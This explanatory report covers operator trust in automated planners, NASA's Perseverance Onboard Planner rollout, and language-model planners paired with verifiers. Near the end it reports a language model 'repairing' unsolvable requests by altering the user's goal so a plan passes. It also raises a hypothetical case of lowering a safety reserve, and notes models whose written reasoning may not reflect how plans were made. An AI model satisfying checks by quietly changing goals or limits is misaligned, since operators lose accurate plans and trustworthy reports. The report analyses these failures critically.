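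Practice may help people use explanations. In the rover task, people who had already used the explanation tool on other tasks tended to do better than newcomers, though this may be partly because more motivated people were more likely to return. The researchers measured their scores but not whether they had learned when to distrust the planner. To teach that, training would have to include plans that look reasonable but are wrong.

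A track record is the most natural basis for trust, but people draw conclusions from it too quickly. In Chen and colleagues' study, trust in the classical planner rose from 5.7 to 6.3 once people learned its plans were correct, though each person saw only two. Two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

Nobody has compared all these methods in one experiment, so any ranking is a judgement. Stating the planner's assumptions and giving users practice with failures seem the most promising methods for unmodelled events, because both direct users' attention to what the planner may have missed. Probabilities and track records mostly describe conditions the planner already handles.

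### From volunteers to operators

Most of these participants were volunteers from online recruitment sites who worked for less than an hour, with at most a small bonus at stake. Eifler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that NASA employees would have been ideal for their rover task but could not take part for administrative reasons. The roboticists in Brandão and colleagues' study were experts, but they only rated their satisfaction.

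Professionals may be better at resisting bad advice, but they still follow some of it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on a tutoring task. When an AI system's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the volunteers 75.5%. When participants saw only the AI's written reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly. A driller knows far more about a well than a volunteer knows about a fictional Mars rover, but also has to supervise for hours, has other work to do and may face pressure to keep the planner running. An experiment with volunteers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the driller's errors.

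The tasks also leave out the events that matter most, which are changes in the world that the planner cannot represent. In the planning studies, the software's model nearly always described the task correctly, because the researchers had invented both, and no participant had to notice such a change. The closest case was the missing link between washer and dryer, which resulted from the researchers simplifying the problem and was not intended as a test.

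None of these studies counted accidents, and one that did would have to be very large. If a rig has one accident per 1,000 shifts and explanations halve that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 shifts with explanations and 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two shifts a day, one rig would need more than 60 years to complete the shifts for each group.

### An experiment that could settle the question

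A study in a realistic simulator could provide an answer sooner. The participants should be people who do the job, such as drillers or plant supervisors, and each should supervise a planner through long stretches of routine work. One group would see only the plan, a second would also receive contrastive explanations, and a third would receive all of that plus the plan's assumptions and the figures behind it. Each session would include some events in which the operator should trust the planner and some in which they should not.

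| Event | Right response |
|---|---|
| A sound plan that looks odd | Let the planner continue |
| A modelled fault, followed by a sound new plan | Let the planner continue |
| A bug that produces a bad plan | Step in |
| A change outside the model, with a convincing explanation based on the old model | Step in |

The researchers would record what operators did, how quickly they did it, how confident they were and whether the simulated machine stayed safe. They would also have to include operators who ignored the explanations in the analysis, because some operators on real rigs will ignore them too. Explanations would pass the test if operators stepped in more often when a plan was bad but no more often when it was good. If operators with explanations let more of both the good and the bad plans continue, the explanations would only have made them more willing to accept the planner's plans.

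If explanations raised the share of operators who caught the change outside the model from 50% to 70%, the experiment would need about 90 operators in each group, or 270 in total, to detect the effect. Testing each operator on several such changes would reduce that number, but after the first one they would be watching for the next. Finding enough operators would therefore probably require several companies to include the test in their regular simulator training, without telling crews which session contained it.

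## What did it take for Perseverance's operators to trust an onboard planner?

Nobody has run that experiment on a rig or in a plant, but on 5 October 2023 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put the Onboard Planner (OBP) in charge of the daily schedule of an irreplaceable machine, the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover's operators have published much of what that took. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, says the planner could succeed only if the operators trusted it. They can't take back control by touching a screen, as a driller can, because the rover is out of contact with Earth most of the time.

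### Fixed sequences and their cost

Earlier Mars rovers worked from a *master sequence*, and so did Perseverance for its first two and a half years. This list of commands sets fixed times for the rover to wake up, heat its motors, start each activity and go back to sleep. Operators have to write it before they know how cold the motors will be or how long a drive will take, so they allow extra time and energy for every activity.

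Much of that margin is wasted. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities finished in 28% less time than planned, on average. For five hours of planned activities, that would be 84 minutes.

Suppose operators allow an hour to heat the wheel motors, two hours to drive and half an hour to take photographs. On the day, heating takes only 40 minutes and driving takes 90.

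| | Fixed sequence | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 10:00–10:40 | 10:00–10:40 |
| Drive | 11:00–12:30 | 10:40–12:10 |
| Photographs | 13:00–13:30 | 12:10–12:40 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 13:30 | 12:40 |

The planner gets the rover to sleep 50 minutes sooner. This matters because Perseverance uses more power while awake than its nuclear generator supplies, and the generator's output falls every year.

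### How the planner works

People still choose the activities and write the commands for each one. They give each activity a time window instead of a fixed start time, along with a priority, an expected duration and energy use, and any conditions that depend on other activities. The planner then chooses the times, including when to heat and when to sleep. It doesn't steer the rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes two drives, on *sols* (Martian days) 1,707 and 1,709, whose routes JPL planned with generative AI. The onboard planner had no part in those routes.

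One program makes the schedule. Like the scheduler that Crosscheck explains, it places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. For each activity, it finds the start times that wouldn't break a condition or use too much power, picks one and adds the necessary heating.

A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If an activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller takes the activity off the schedule, and the first program tries to find a new time for it.

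The rover makes a completely new schedule only after certain events, such as when it wakes up, or when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that this takes six seconds on average, on a 133 MHz processor that the planner shares with about 90 other tasks.

In the terms used for the inspection robot, a slow drive is variation within the model's bounds and a failed drive is a modelled fault. The planner can't represent most of the reasons a drive might fail, but it often doesn't need to. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, describe stalled steering motors on sols 1,047 and 1,052, when the brakes closed before the motors had slowed enough, which could have damaged them. The operators stopped driving, traced the problem to the way pairs of brakes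 share a circuit, and resumed on sol 1,066 with new settings. The planner could reschedule the rest of the day using only the fact that the drive had failed, but people had to work out that driving again might damage the rover.

### Keeping the design simple enough to verify

JPL calls the whole system, including the ground tools, Simple Planner. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team targeted the largest inefficiencies and accepted that some resources would go unused.

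The clearest example is that the scheduler never revisits an earlier choice. If 20 activities have five possible start times each, it examines at most 100 options, while a scheduler that tried every combination would examine 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. The simpler scheduler will sometimes miss a schedule that exists, but engineers can put a limit on how long it runs.

The team also proved that the planner always finishes. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how they replaced a root-finding algorithm, which makes repeated approximations and may not settle on an answer, with a constant-time lookup in a table of heating times. Every other part of the scheduler also works on an input of limited size, so the whole calculation must end. The proof means the rover won't wait forever for a schedule, but it doesn't show that the schedule is safe.

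The team gave up some improvements because verifying them would have taken too much work. Making a schedule takes time, so the planner leaves a short period, the *commit window*, in which it can't place new activities. Researchers at JPL had built a model that predicted how long each calculation would take, which would have let the planner adjust this window. The team decided the gain didn't justify the extra complexity and testing, and used a fixed-length window instead.

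JPL also built several features that it never switched on, including preferred start times, limits on data volume and groups of alternative activities (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The detailed reasons varied, but each feature would have taken more testing and preparation than its value to the operators justified.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) warns that operators might expect the rover to save energy by grouping activities sensibly, and be surprised by how "dumb" it is. It recommends training them to expect that nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if that wastes energy. This seems a sound basis for calibrated trust, since operators who can predict the planner's usual schedules, even inefficient ones, are better able to notice when a schedule is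 wrong.

### The test campaign

JPL hoped to start using the planner 90 days after Perseverance landed in February 2021, but it paused the project in April 2020, before launch. It did most of the testing for the first release in spring 2022, when it had more than a year of real operations to draw on.

The testers on the Earth Observing One satellite had mostly varied whole scenarios. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for a rover, which is more complicated than the satellite and works in a less predictable environment. Their team mainly tested one capability at a time, such as heating, waking up or working with the fault protection. A table matched each requirement to the groups of tests (*verification activities*) that provided evidence for it. Colleagues reviewed each group before the tests to check whether it covered its requirements, and afterwards to examine the results.

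One test covered what happens to the rest of the day when an activity fails. Parjan and Gaines based it on how the driving team arranges its activities.

| Activity | Condition for running | After A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | – |
| B | None | Unaffected |
| C | A has succeeded and B has finished | Drops out of the schedule |
| D | C has finished or isn't scheduled | Runs |
| E | D has finished or isn't scheduled | Runs |

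During the run, the test engineer sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly removed C and kept D and E. If D and E had each required the activity before it to finish, the failure of A would have cancelled both. With no condition on D, the planner could have moved it ahead of C. The condition "finished or isn't scheduled" keeps the activities in order without letting one failure cancel everything after it.

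A related test covered a less obvious rule, about conditions that refer to a nonexistent activity. Suppose B may run only if activity X isn't scheduled, and X doesn't exist in the current plan or the two before it. The condition is literally true, but the planner treats it as false and doesn't run B. So if an operator types the wrong identifier, the rover will skip an activity instead of running it at the wrong time. An operator who doesn't know the rule would be baffled when B doesn't run.

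Engineers ran these tests on four systems, which Reich and Chien compare.

| Test system | Planner | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating and mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation testbed | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Rover on Earth | Real | Real | Real | Real |

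They did most of the formal testing on the workstation version, which runs six to eight times faster than real time.

The tests for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 verification activities, and the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. The team resolved some of them by giving operators a rule to follow instead of correcting the software, so the planner's safety depends partly on operators following those rules. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. Reich and Chien later reported 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, but only 139 requirements and guidance items, probably because they counted requirements differently.

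The team also adapted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and ran them with the planner in control. Because the team had these real plans, it dropped the formal *Monte Carlo* tests, in which a computer picks conditions at random. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

Replaying real plans is a good way to make tests representative, but the rover had carried out those plans under fixed sequences. Some situations arise only because the planner works, such as one Waldram describes in which it saves so much energy that the battery is nearly full. To avoid overcharging the battery, the planner keeps the computer awake, which drains the battery by more than the surplus. A replay includes such a situation only if the simulator models the energy savings correctly.

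### Handing over control in stages

From landing, long before the onboard planner controlled the rover, operators used Copilot, a ground scheduler with the same underlying algorithms. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) also describes a simulator built from the real flight software and a tool called Crosscheck, which shows why an activity didn't fit. These tools let operators get used to stating time windows and conditions while people still set the final times. They planned this way routinely from 25 August 2023.

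JPL ran three successful trials on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and handled only dummy activities, which moved nothing. It started some early and some late, and stopped one that ran too long. The second trial added radio sessions, heating, sleeping and waking. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole sol, with real science and engineering activities.

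The team had prepared the plans for these trials well in advance, so the trials tested the rover but not the operators' daily routine. To test that routine, JPL held a readiness test from 2 to 14 August with the usual staff, tools and deadlines, using the rover on Earth in place of the one on Mars. Operators used the results of one simulated sol to plan the next. They fully met every objective except heating across the change from one plan to the next, which they partly met. Waldram notes that Mars missions rarely, if ever, attempt such a test while operating a rover, and that staff had to work on their days off.

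More than 150 people attended the training, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. JPL also created a role called the Onboard Planner Chair. The Chair was the expert present when operators built a plan and when they examined what the rover had done with it. Operators could have come to depend on the Chair, as drillers did on their coaches, but JPL designed the role to be temporary, and other engineers took over its duties after about six months.

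The first release kept activities in their original order, although the planner could stretch or compress the timeline. The ground tools automatically added conditions that limited how far an activity could move and which activities could overlap. Connell and colleagues consider this extra work worthwhile because it built trust and let the team test the remaining features later. Once operators were used to the system, lifting these limits became the team's main goal. The second release, in spring 2024, let the planner change the order and add optional activities when energy allowed. JPL had planned a third stage but dropped most of it because the first two had already provided enough benefit.

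Before the handover, the team also discussed what would make it go back to fixed sequences. The criteria that Hazelrig and colleagues list are mostly about workload. A ten-hour shift would be acceptable on the first day, but the team would reconsider if shifts for single-sol plans stayed at eight hours or more. It would also add up each role's workarounds, weighted by complexity and duration. The rule for heating was much stricter, and the team would probably go back if heating "even so much as looks at us weirdly". Agreeing on such conditions in advance probably helps doubters accept a trial, because they know it can end.

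### What the operators thought

Scientists worried that the new onboard planner (OBP) would disrupt their observations, and that their colleagues would spend their time working out its odd behaviour. JPL held weekly meetings with the instrument teams from February to May 2023. It told them they would still control what happened and when it was allowed to happen, and that the planner would only adjust the times within those limits. One scientist wrote that "'optional' is our friend with OBP" after the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day.

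Connell and colleagues say that winning agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software. Waldram writes that operators came to trust the planner once they were used to the new way of planning, developers had confirmed that the ground tools represented the conditions correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. Persuasion evidently helped too, since Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly thank a "Salesman of the Year" in their acknowledgements. Operators may also have had good reasons for their trust, but nobody has measured how much those reasons and persuasion each contributed.

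Two studies of Mars rover operators might have filled this gap. In *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten operators for about an hour each, two years before the planner took over. The researchers concluded that operators would trust an autonomous system more if it analysed risks accurately and explained them clearly. They also expected that specialists would be needed to mediate between scientists and the software, much as the Chair later did. They based these recommendations on how people negotiated plans with one another and did not measure trust in a planner.

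The interviews showed that scientists often didn't know exactly what they wanted at the start of the day, and worked it out by comparing options and talking to colleagues. This is a problem for any planner, which needs a complete list of priorities and conditions, including for situations that may never arise. Operators who approve such a list haven't necessarily thought through everything it allows.

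In the follow-up, *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed about 45 people over five sols, about two years after the landing, so probably before the planner took control. The researchers were originally interested in autonomy but had by then turned to the design of human teams. Neither study can show whether the operators' confidence in the planner was justified.

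Hazelrig and colleagues admit that their confidence has limits. An autonomous system's failures are less familiar than a simple command error and harder to correct, which can shake even experienced operators. They write that people tolerate this "sense of helplessness" only because the benefits are large enough. Some workarounds in the heating software are invisible to users, so the rover can seem to break the laws of physics. In early 2025, the team was also still using three inconsistent power models.

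### The record on Mars

Within two weeks of taking over, the planner controlled rock sampling attempts on sols 942 and 947. Some people had thought the team would never allow this because sampling was too complex and risky. Both attempts failed. Moffi and colleagues report that the planner switched the rover off after each one, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The team could therefore try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

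Longer drives added nearly 800 metres in the first year. In a 2025 talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien reported that 96% of optional activities ran successfully in an informal analysis of more than 300 sols. Before the handover, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* had forecast that the planner could reduce energy use by up to 20% and complete some campaigns in 25% fewer days. Nobody seems to have published overall measurements to compare with these forecasts.

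JPL staff write an incident report whenever something on the mission goes wrong or surprises them. From October 2023 to early 2025, they wrote 159, and 25 concerned Simple Planner. None of the 25 led the team to stop using it. Waldram counted reports broadly, and most of the 25 were about problems that people caught on the ground. Six involved failed activities.

| Cause of the failed activities | Incidents |
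|---|---|
| Heating data and settings | 3.5 |
| Planner software | 1.5 |
| Process for using a ground tool | 1 |

The halves are probably one incident with two causes. Gaines counts five incidents in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software, and the rover lost activities in two of them. In one, an activity didn't get onto the schedule. In the other, the rover rejected a plan file that arrived by an unusual route.

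Incident reports don't seem to have become rarer with experience. Moffi and colleagues counted 19 in the first 204 plans, and Waldram's total was 25 after 257 plans. That is about nine reports per 100 plans at first and eleven per 100 in the following three months. The difference could easily be chance, and the later release gave the planner more freedom, but the figures don't show that the surprises had stopped.

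By 25 September 2025, the planner had made 10,688 schedules and executed 384 plans over 656 sols. By December 2025, it had run over 400 plans covering more than 700 sols. The International Astronautical Federation published these December figures, the newest public totals, in the abstract of a talk that Chien was due to give in October 2026.

### How much 384 plans can show

No anomaly in those 384 plans made the team return to fixed sequences. By the rule of three, an engineer can be 95% confident that the rate of such reversions is below 3/384, or about 0.8% per plan. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because at that rate the team would expect three reversions in two years.

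Even this bound holds only if the system stayed the same, but the second release, in spring 2024, let the planner reorder activities. If about 100 of the plans came before that release, only 284 used the new version, and the bound rises to 1.1%. The calculation also requires the plans to be independent, but consecutive plans share the same season, ground and ageing battery. The bound applies to future plans only if they resemble past ones, which becomes less certain as the generator weakens and the rover reaches steeper terrain.

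A reversion is also an odd measure of failure, because people decide whether it happens. The team wanted to avoid switching back and forth, since staff would have to stay trained in both methods and might confuse them. Going back was possible, because the team returned to fixed sequences for about three weeks in late 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. The team also has to use fixed sequences for software updates and whenever the rover is in safe mode, and it doesn't count those periods as reversions. Like the utilisation figure for DrillOps, a long run without reversions shows that the organisation relied on the planner, but not that each operator trusted it or that the planner never made a dangerous request.

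An operator can learn more about ordinary reliability from the failed activities. If no plan had more than one, six in 257 plans is a rate of about 2.3%, and an engineer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4.6%. A mission can accept that rate because a lost observation is usually harmless. A planner whose failed activities could injure someone would need a far lower rate.

### The protection behind the planner

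If the planner had made a dangerous request, other software would probably have stopped it. Gaines describes a design in which the protections that guard against mistakes in human commands also apply to the planner. The planner can't move the radio sessions, and it operates the instruments only by starting command sequences that people have written. When it requests that the rover sleep, the program that handles the request checks that sleep won't interrupt a radio session. Separate monitors watch the power, battery charge and temperatures, and JPL added new ones for the battery and for errors in the plan.

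People also check every plan before they send it. The team first expected to simulate the many ways a day could turn out, but it now simulates only the most likely one and deals with problems as they occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough, because the operators' conditions rule out most alternatives and the other protections remain in place. But the simulator works from predicted temperatures and battery charge, so it is least informative when those predictions are wrong.

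This arrangement is good engineering, and it resembles the runtime assurance that aviation uses. It also means that the record on Mars reflects the planner, its protections and its operators together. Nobody seems to have published how often the protections blocked or corrected something the planner did. The 384 plans are decent evidence about the planner itself if the protections never had to intervene, but mainly evidence that the protections work if they intervened every week.

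### What an industrial user could copy

Almost everything public about this case comes from JPL, and most of it from people who built or tested the planner. Verma and colleagues, writing as users of the system, confirm that it has been active for every robotic activity since sol 934, but one of them also worked on the planner. JPL took all its trust-building steps with one team and one rover, so no comparison can show which steps mattered. The training may have been essential, or operators might have accepted the planner without it after seeing how much energy it saved.

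The operators were also unusually well prepared to accept the planner. Perseverance had been driving itself around obstacles since its first year, and they often chose to let it. A drilling crew or plant supervisor may not have similar experience.

Some of the steps would be easy to copy. A plant could run the inspection robot's planner on an office computer for a few months while people still set the times, and compare its schedules with theirs. It could also let the planner change only start times at first, agree beforehand on what would end the trial, and appoint an expert for the first six months. Schlumberger's simulator, shadow mode and coaches served similar purposes. The fact that two organisations arrived at similar methods is modest evidence that the methods are practical, but not that they produce well-founded trust.

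Other parts would be hard to copy. JPL took seven years from the start of development to first use, including the pause. It has a nearly identical rover on Earth for tests and a team that spends about six hours preparing each plan. A company with 28 rigs couldn't give each one that much attention, but it could spread the cost of testing over all of them if they were similar enough.

When Perseverance has a problem, it can also usually wait for hours while people on Earth study the data, and nobody is nearby to get hurt. A drilling rig may have only a few tens of seconds to respond. On Mars, the planner has been able to reschedule a day when a drive fails or a motor is cold, and experts have been able to deal with the rest later. An industrial buyer who wants to rely on this example should first find out how long their own machine can wait for experts, and ask the vendor how often the system's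 protections have had to overrule the planner.

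## Does the answer change when a language model makes the plan?

In December 2025, two years after the Onboard Planner took over Perseverance's daily schedule, a *language model* planned two of the rover's drives. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and often images, to respond to almost any request. They need no hand-written domain model. If the inspection robot's supervisor typed that scaffolding was blocking the passage to valve A, a language model could suggest another route, a later start or a call to the contractors, even if no engineer had encoded these options.

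But a plan made by a language model comes with no guarantee. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the model may produce an invalid plan or fail to find a plan when one exists.

A language model's stated reasons are also weaker evidence than a classical planner's. A classical planner's explanation comes from the same domain model as its plan, whereas a language model's reasons are further generated text, which may not match how it arrived at the plan. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) paused language models in the middle of their written reasoning and had them write out the plan so far. In about 30% of the cases where the largest model ended with a correct plan, it had not written one at any pause, although it may have formed one between pauses. On 100 elevator problems, the same model ended with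 a wrong plan 32 times, and in 27 of those cases it had already reached a correct plan and replaced it.

### How well language models plan now

The best language models now match specialised planners on some problems. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new problems in the standard planning language and checked every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245 with one attempt at each problem, while the best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. However, the problems left out timing and quantities such as battery charge, which make the inspection robot's trip difficult. The language models also used far more computing power.

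Results are worse when the model has to plan from pictures or act in a simulated world. In *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of hard visual car-routing puzzles on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts with feedback. Most of its first-attempt failures occurred where cars got in each other's way. *MindTopo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on easy spatial planning tasks, while people scored almost 100%. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Opus 5.5 scored 48% on 157 planning tasks, mostly simulated housework and science experiments.

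These scores will soon be out of date, but two other findings may stay relevant for longer. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a language model block-stacking problems and gradually replaced the meaningful names. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, and the model never declined to answer. Gemini's results suggest that replacing names affects the best models much less. Still, a plant that labels its valves with codes should test a language model on those codes, and should not expect it to decline problems it can't solve.

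*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning improved judgements about single steps, such as whether an action is allowed. Neither helped much with judgements about what is still reachable, which the inspection robot needs at valve A to work out whether it can still get home. The study covered only fairly small models, so the largest ones may do better.

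### Checking the plan with a verifier

One way to use a language model safely is to let it write the plan and have a separate program check it. The SafeInferCom system does this while the model is still reasoning:

1. When the language model writes a word such as "wait" or "hmm", the system pauses it and has it write out its current plan.
2. VAL checks that plan against the domain model.
3. If the plan is valid, the system stops and uses it. If the plan is allowed but incomplete, the reasoning continues. If a step breaks a rule, the system adds VAL's error message to the text.
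4. If the same error turns up three times in a row, the system tells the language model to rethink its whole approach.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 500 problems with language models of three sizes. The table shows the results for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 82.8% |
| With checks during reasoning | 93.2% |
| With checks during reasoning and up to three rounds | 98.4% |
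| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% |

These percentages measure usefulness more than safety. Without a verifier, 86 of the 500 plans would have been wrong, and nothing would have flagged them. With all the checks, eight problems remained unsolved, but VAL had rejected those plans, so a machine could stay where it was. A user should ask what the machine does when the verifier rejects the last attempt. Self-checking is a poor substitute for a verifier, because the largest model revised its faulty drafts only 37% of the time without one.

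Despite Fast Downward's perfect score, Xu and colleagues see a use for language models in settings that have a validator but no ready-made planner. One example is VirtualHome, a simulated household, where the full method raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 61%.

VAL also needs a domain model, so someone still has to write by hand the model that the language model was supposed to make unnecessary. The limits of a hand-written model therefore still apply. Suppose another robot is on the inspection robot's dock, and the language model sensibly proposes waiting nearby until the dock is free. VAL rejects this plan because the domain model has no action for waiting. The plant must then either give up the guarantee by making an exception or run only verified plans and lose much of the flexibility that made the language model attractive.

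The verifier can't detect a mistaken starting state either. In a demonstration with a robotic arm, a second AI model turned a photograph of some blocks into the formal starting state, and VAL checked the plan against that. If a block had been hidden in the photograph, VAL would have approved a plan that didn't account for it. Xu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover such errors, omissions in the domain model, or failures during physical execution.

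### A verifier that can answer "unknown"

Many classical planning models treat any unlisted fact as false. If the description of the plant doesn't mention scaffolding, the planner assumes there is none. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of logic, in which a missing fact is unknown. Its verifier checks a household robot's plan against formal safety rules, then approves the plan, explains why a step is dangerous (for example, a metal pot in a running microwave can cause sparks), or asks the user for the missing fact.

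In simulated household tasks, the language model alone produced hazardous actions in 11.9% of cases and met 56.8% of its goals. With a verifier that rejected bad plans and explained why, it produced no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of its goals. The explanations helped, since a version that rejected bad plans without them met only 63.4%.

The zero depends heavily on the facts given to the verifier, which were correct because the researchers checked each scene description by hand. In a separate test on 30 scenes, their own image software produced the descriptions with 76.3% accuracy. They also planted contradictions and gaps in the descriptions, and the system asked for clarification every time. But if the software records a metal pot as plastic and nothing else in the description conflicts with that, the system has no contradiction to detect.

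The rules matter just as much. The system draws them from two sources, and when it used only one, hazardous actions rose to 11%, about the same as with no verifier. Even the full system failed to reject 12.1% of the tasks that the benchmark classes as inherently unsafe, so "no hazardous actions" doesn't mean that it refused every unsafe task. Wu and colleagues warn that the word "verifiable" may create "a false sense of absolute security" and lead users to remove human oversight.

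### Leaving the planning to a classical planner

A language model can also translate the user's request and leave the planning to other software. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes an early example, LLM+P. Engineers supply a fixed domain model, the language model turns a request in everyday language into a formal starting state and goal, and a classical planner finds the plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a loop in which the language model uses feedback from the planner to repair the formal problem.

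The plan is then valid for the problem as written, but the language model may have written the wrong problem. Suppose the supervisor asks for a picture of valve A "and the usual return", and the language model leaves the return out of the goal. The planner produces a two-step plan that ends at the valve with 40 units of charge. VAL approves the plan because the goal doesn't include returning to the dock. Feedback from the planner doesn't reveal the omission either, because the problem as written has a solution. The supervisor could catch the mistake by reading a plain-language version of the formal goal before the robot leaves.

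Vieira da Silva and colleagues give the language model a smaller role in their own system, which plans work for a modular production line in a laboratory. The plans come from a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all hold at once. The language model answers questions, explains the solver's results and, when no plan exists, suggests changes to the model of the plant. A person must approve each change.

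| Task | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the plant | 9 of 10 |
| Explain a plan | 4 of 4 |
| Explain why no plan exists | 3 of 4 |
| Change the model until a plan exists | 5 of 5 |

In one of the last five cases, a user reported that the conveyor was defective. The system found the conveyor in the model, removed it with the user's permission and made a new plan without it. This approach is promising for unmodelled events because the language model interprets the event and the solver still makes the plan. The inspection robot's supervisor could have the blocked passage removed from the robot's map in the same way.

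The danger is that a language model can repair an unsolvable request by changing what the user asked for. One request named a station that the conveyor couldn't reach. In two of five runs, the language model proposed changing the destination to the station where the transport began. This made the constraints consistent, so the solver dropped the transport step and returned a valid plan that left out what the user wanted. The solver can check whether the repaired constraint model is consistent, but not whether it is true or still expresses the user's wishes.

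For the inspection robot, a repair could do harm. If both drives are slow, the trip ends with 4 units of charge, below the reserve of 10. The easiest way to make that plan valid is to lower the reserve to 4. The researchers counted a change as successful if the system applied it and then found a plan, so this repair would have counted as a success. An approval step protects users only if they understand what they are approving, and the study included no real non-expert users. It would be safer to lock limits such as the reserve so that the language model can't propose changing them.

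### What VeriPlan's users thought

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gave ordinary users a verifier for plans made by a language model. The language model extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into formal logic. The system then translates the rules back into English for the user to confirm. The user sets how strictly each rule applies with sliders, and a model checker checks the language model's plan against the rules.

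Twelve people recruited through university mailing lists each worked on two of three tasks: cooking for a dinner party, scheduling a busy week, and escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room. They tried four versions of the system in random order and rated each on seven-point scales. The table shows where the full system scored significantly higher than a reduced version.

| Compared with | Perceived performance | Usefulness | Ease of use | Satisfaction |
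|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | – | p = 0.047 | – | – |
| No rule translator | p = 0.001 | p = 0.009 | – | p = 0.007 |
| Language model alone | p = 0.001 | p = 0.026 | – | p = 0.010 |

All four measures are opinions, including perceived performance, which is how good people thought the plans were. Lee and colleagues don't report how many plans broke a rule or how often people accepted a bad one, so higher satisfaction is not evidence of greater safety.

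According to the interviews, five people gave up after at most two attempts when the rule translator was missing, because they could see that the system had misunderstood their rules. Their distrust seems well founded. However, one participant used VeriPlan's flexibility slider to relax a safety rule to 70%. The rule barred family members from moving around unescorted, and the task described escorts as a hospital safety requirement. VeriPlan can still count a plan that breaks a relaxed rule as valid, though it notifies the user.

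The translation can also lose something. One of VeriPlan's own examples is a rule that the user will cook dinner first, and after that help with homework, walk the dog and clean up. The corresponding formula has the form

G(F *dinner* ∧ F *homework* ∧ F *dog* ∧ F *cleaning*),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at some point from now on". It requires all four activities but says nothing about their order, so walking the dog before dinner would not break it. Users who see only an English version may not notice, especially if the language model puts the word "after" back in.

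### Two drives on Mars

For two Perseverance drives in December 2025, JPL had Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, plan the route. Human planners at JPL usually do this, placing waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. They are experts, and they had time to check Claude's plan.

Claude worked from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, and criticised and revised its own work. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for earlier Mars rovers.

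The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and, according to JPL, verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. A single simulated drive can produce many readings, so this figure doesn't measure how many situations they tried.

The engineers also reviewed the route themselves, and Anthropic reports that it needed only minor changes. Images from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly than the view from orbit, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

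On Mars, the rover's AutoNav software maps the ground ahead with stereo cameras and steers around obstacles between waypoints. An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated from moment to moment on the second drive. AutoNav had a long record by then, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that it has driven most of the rover's journey.

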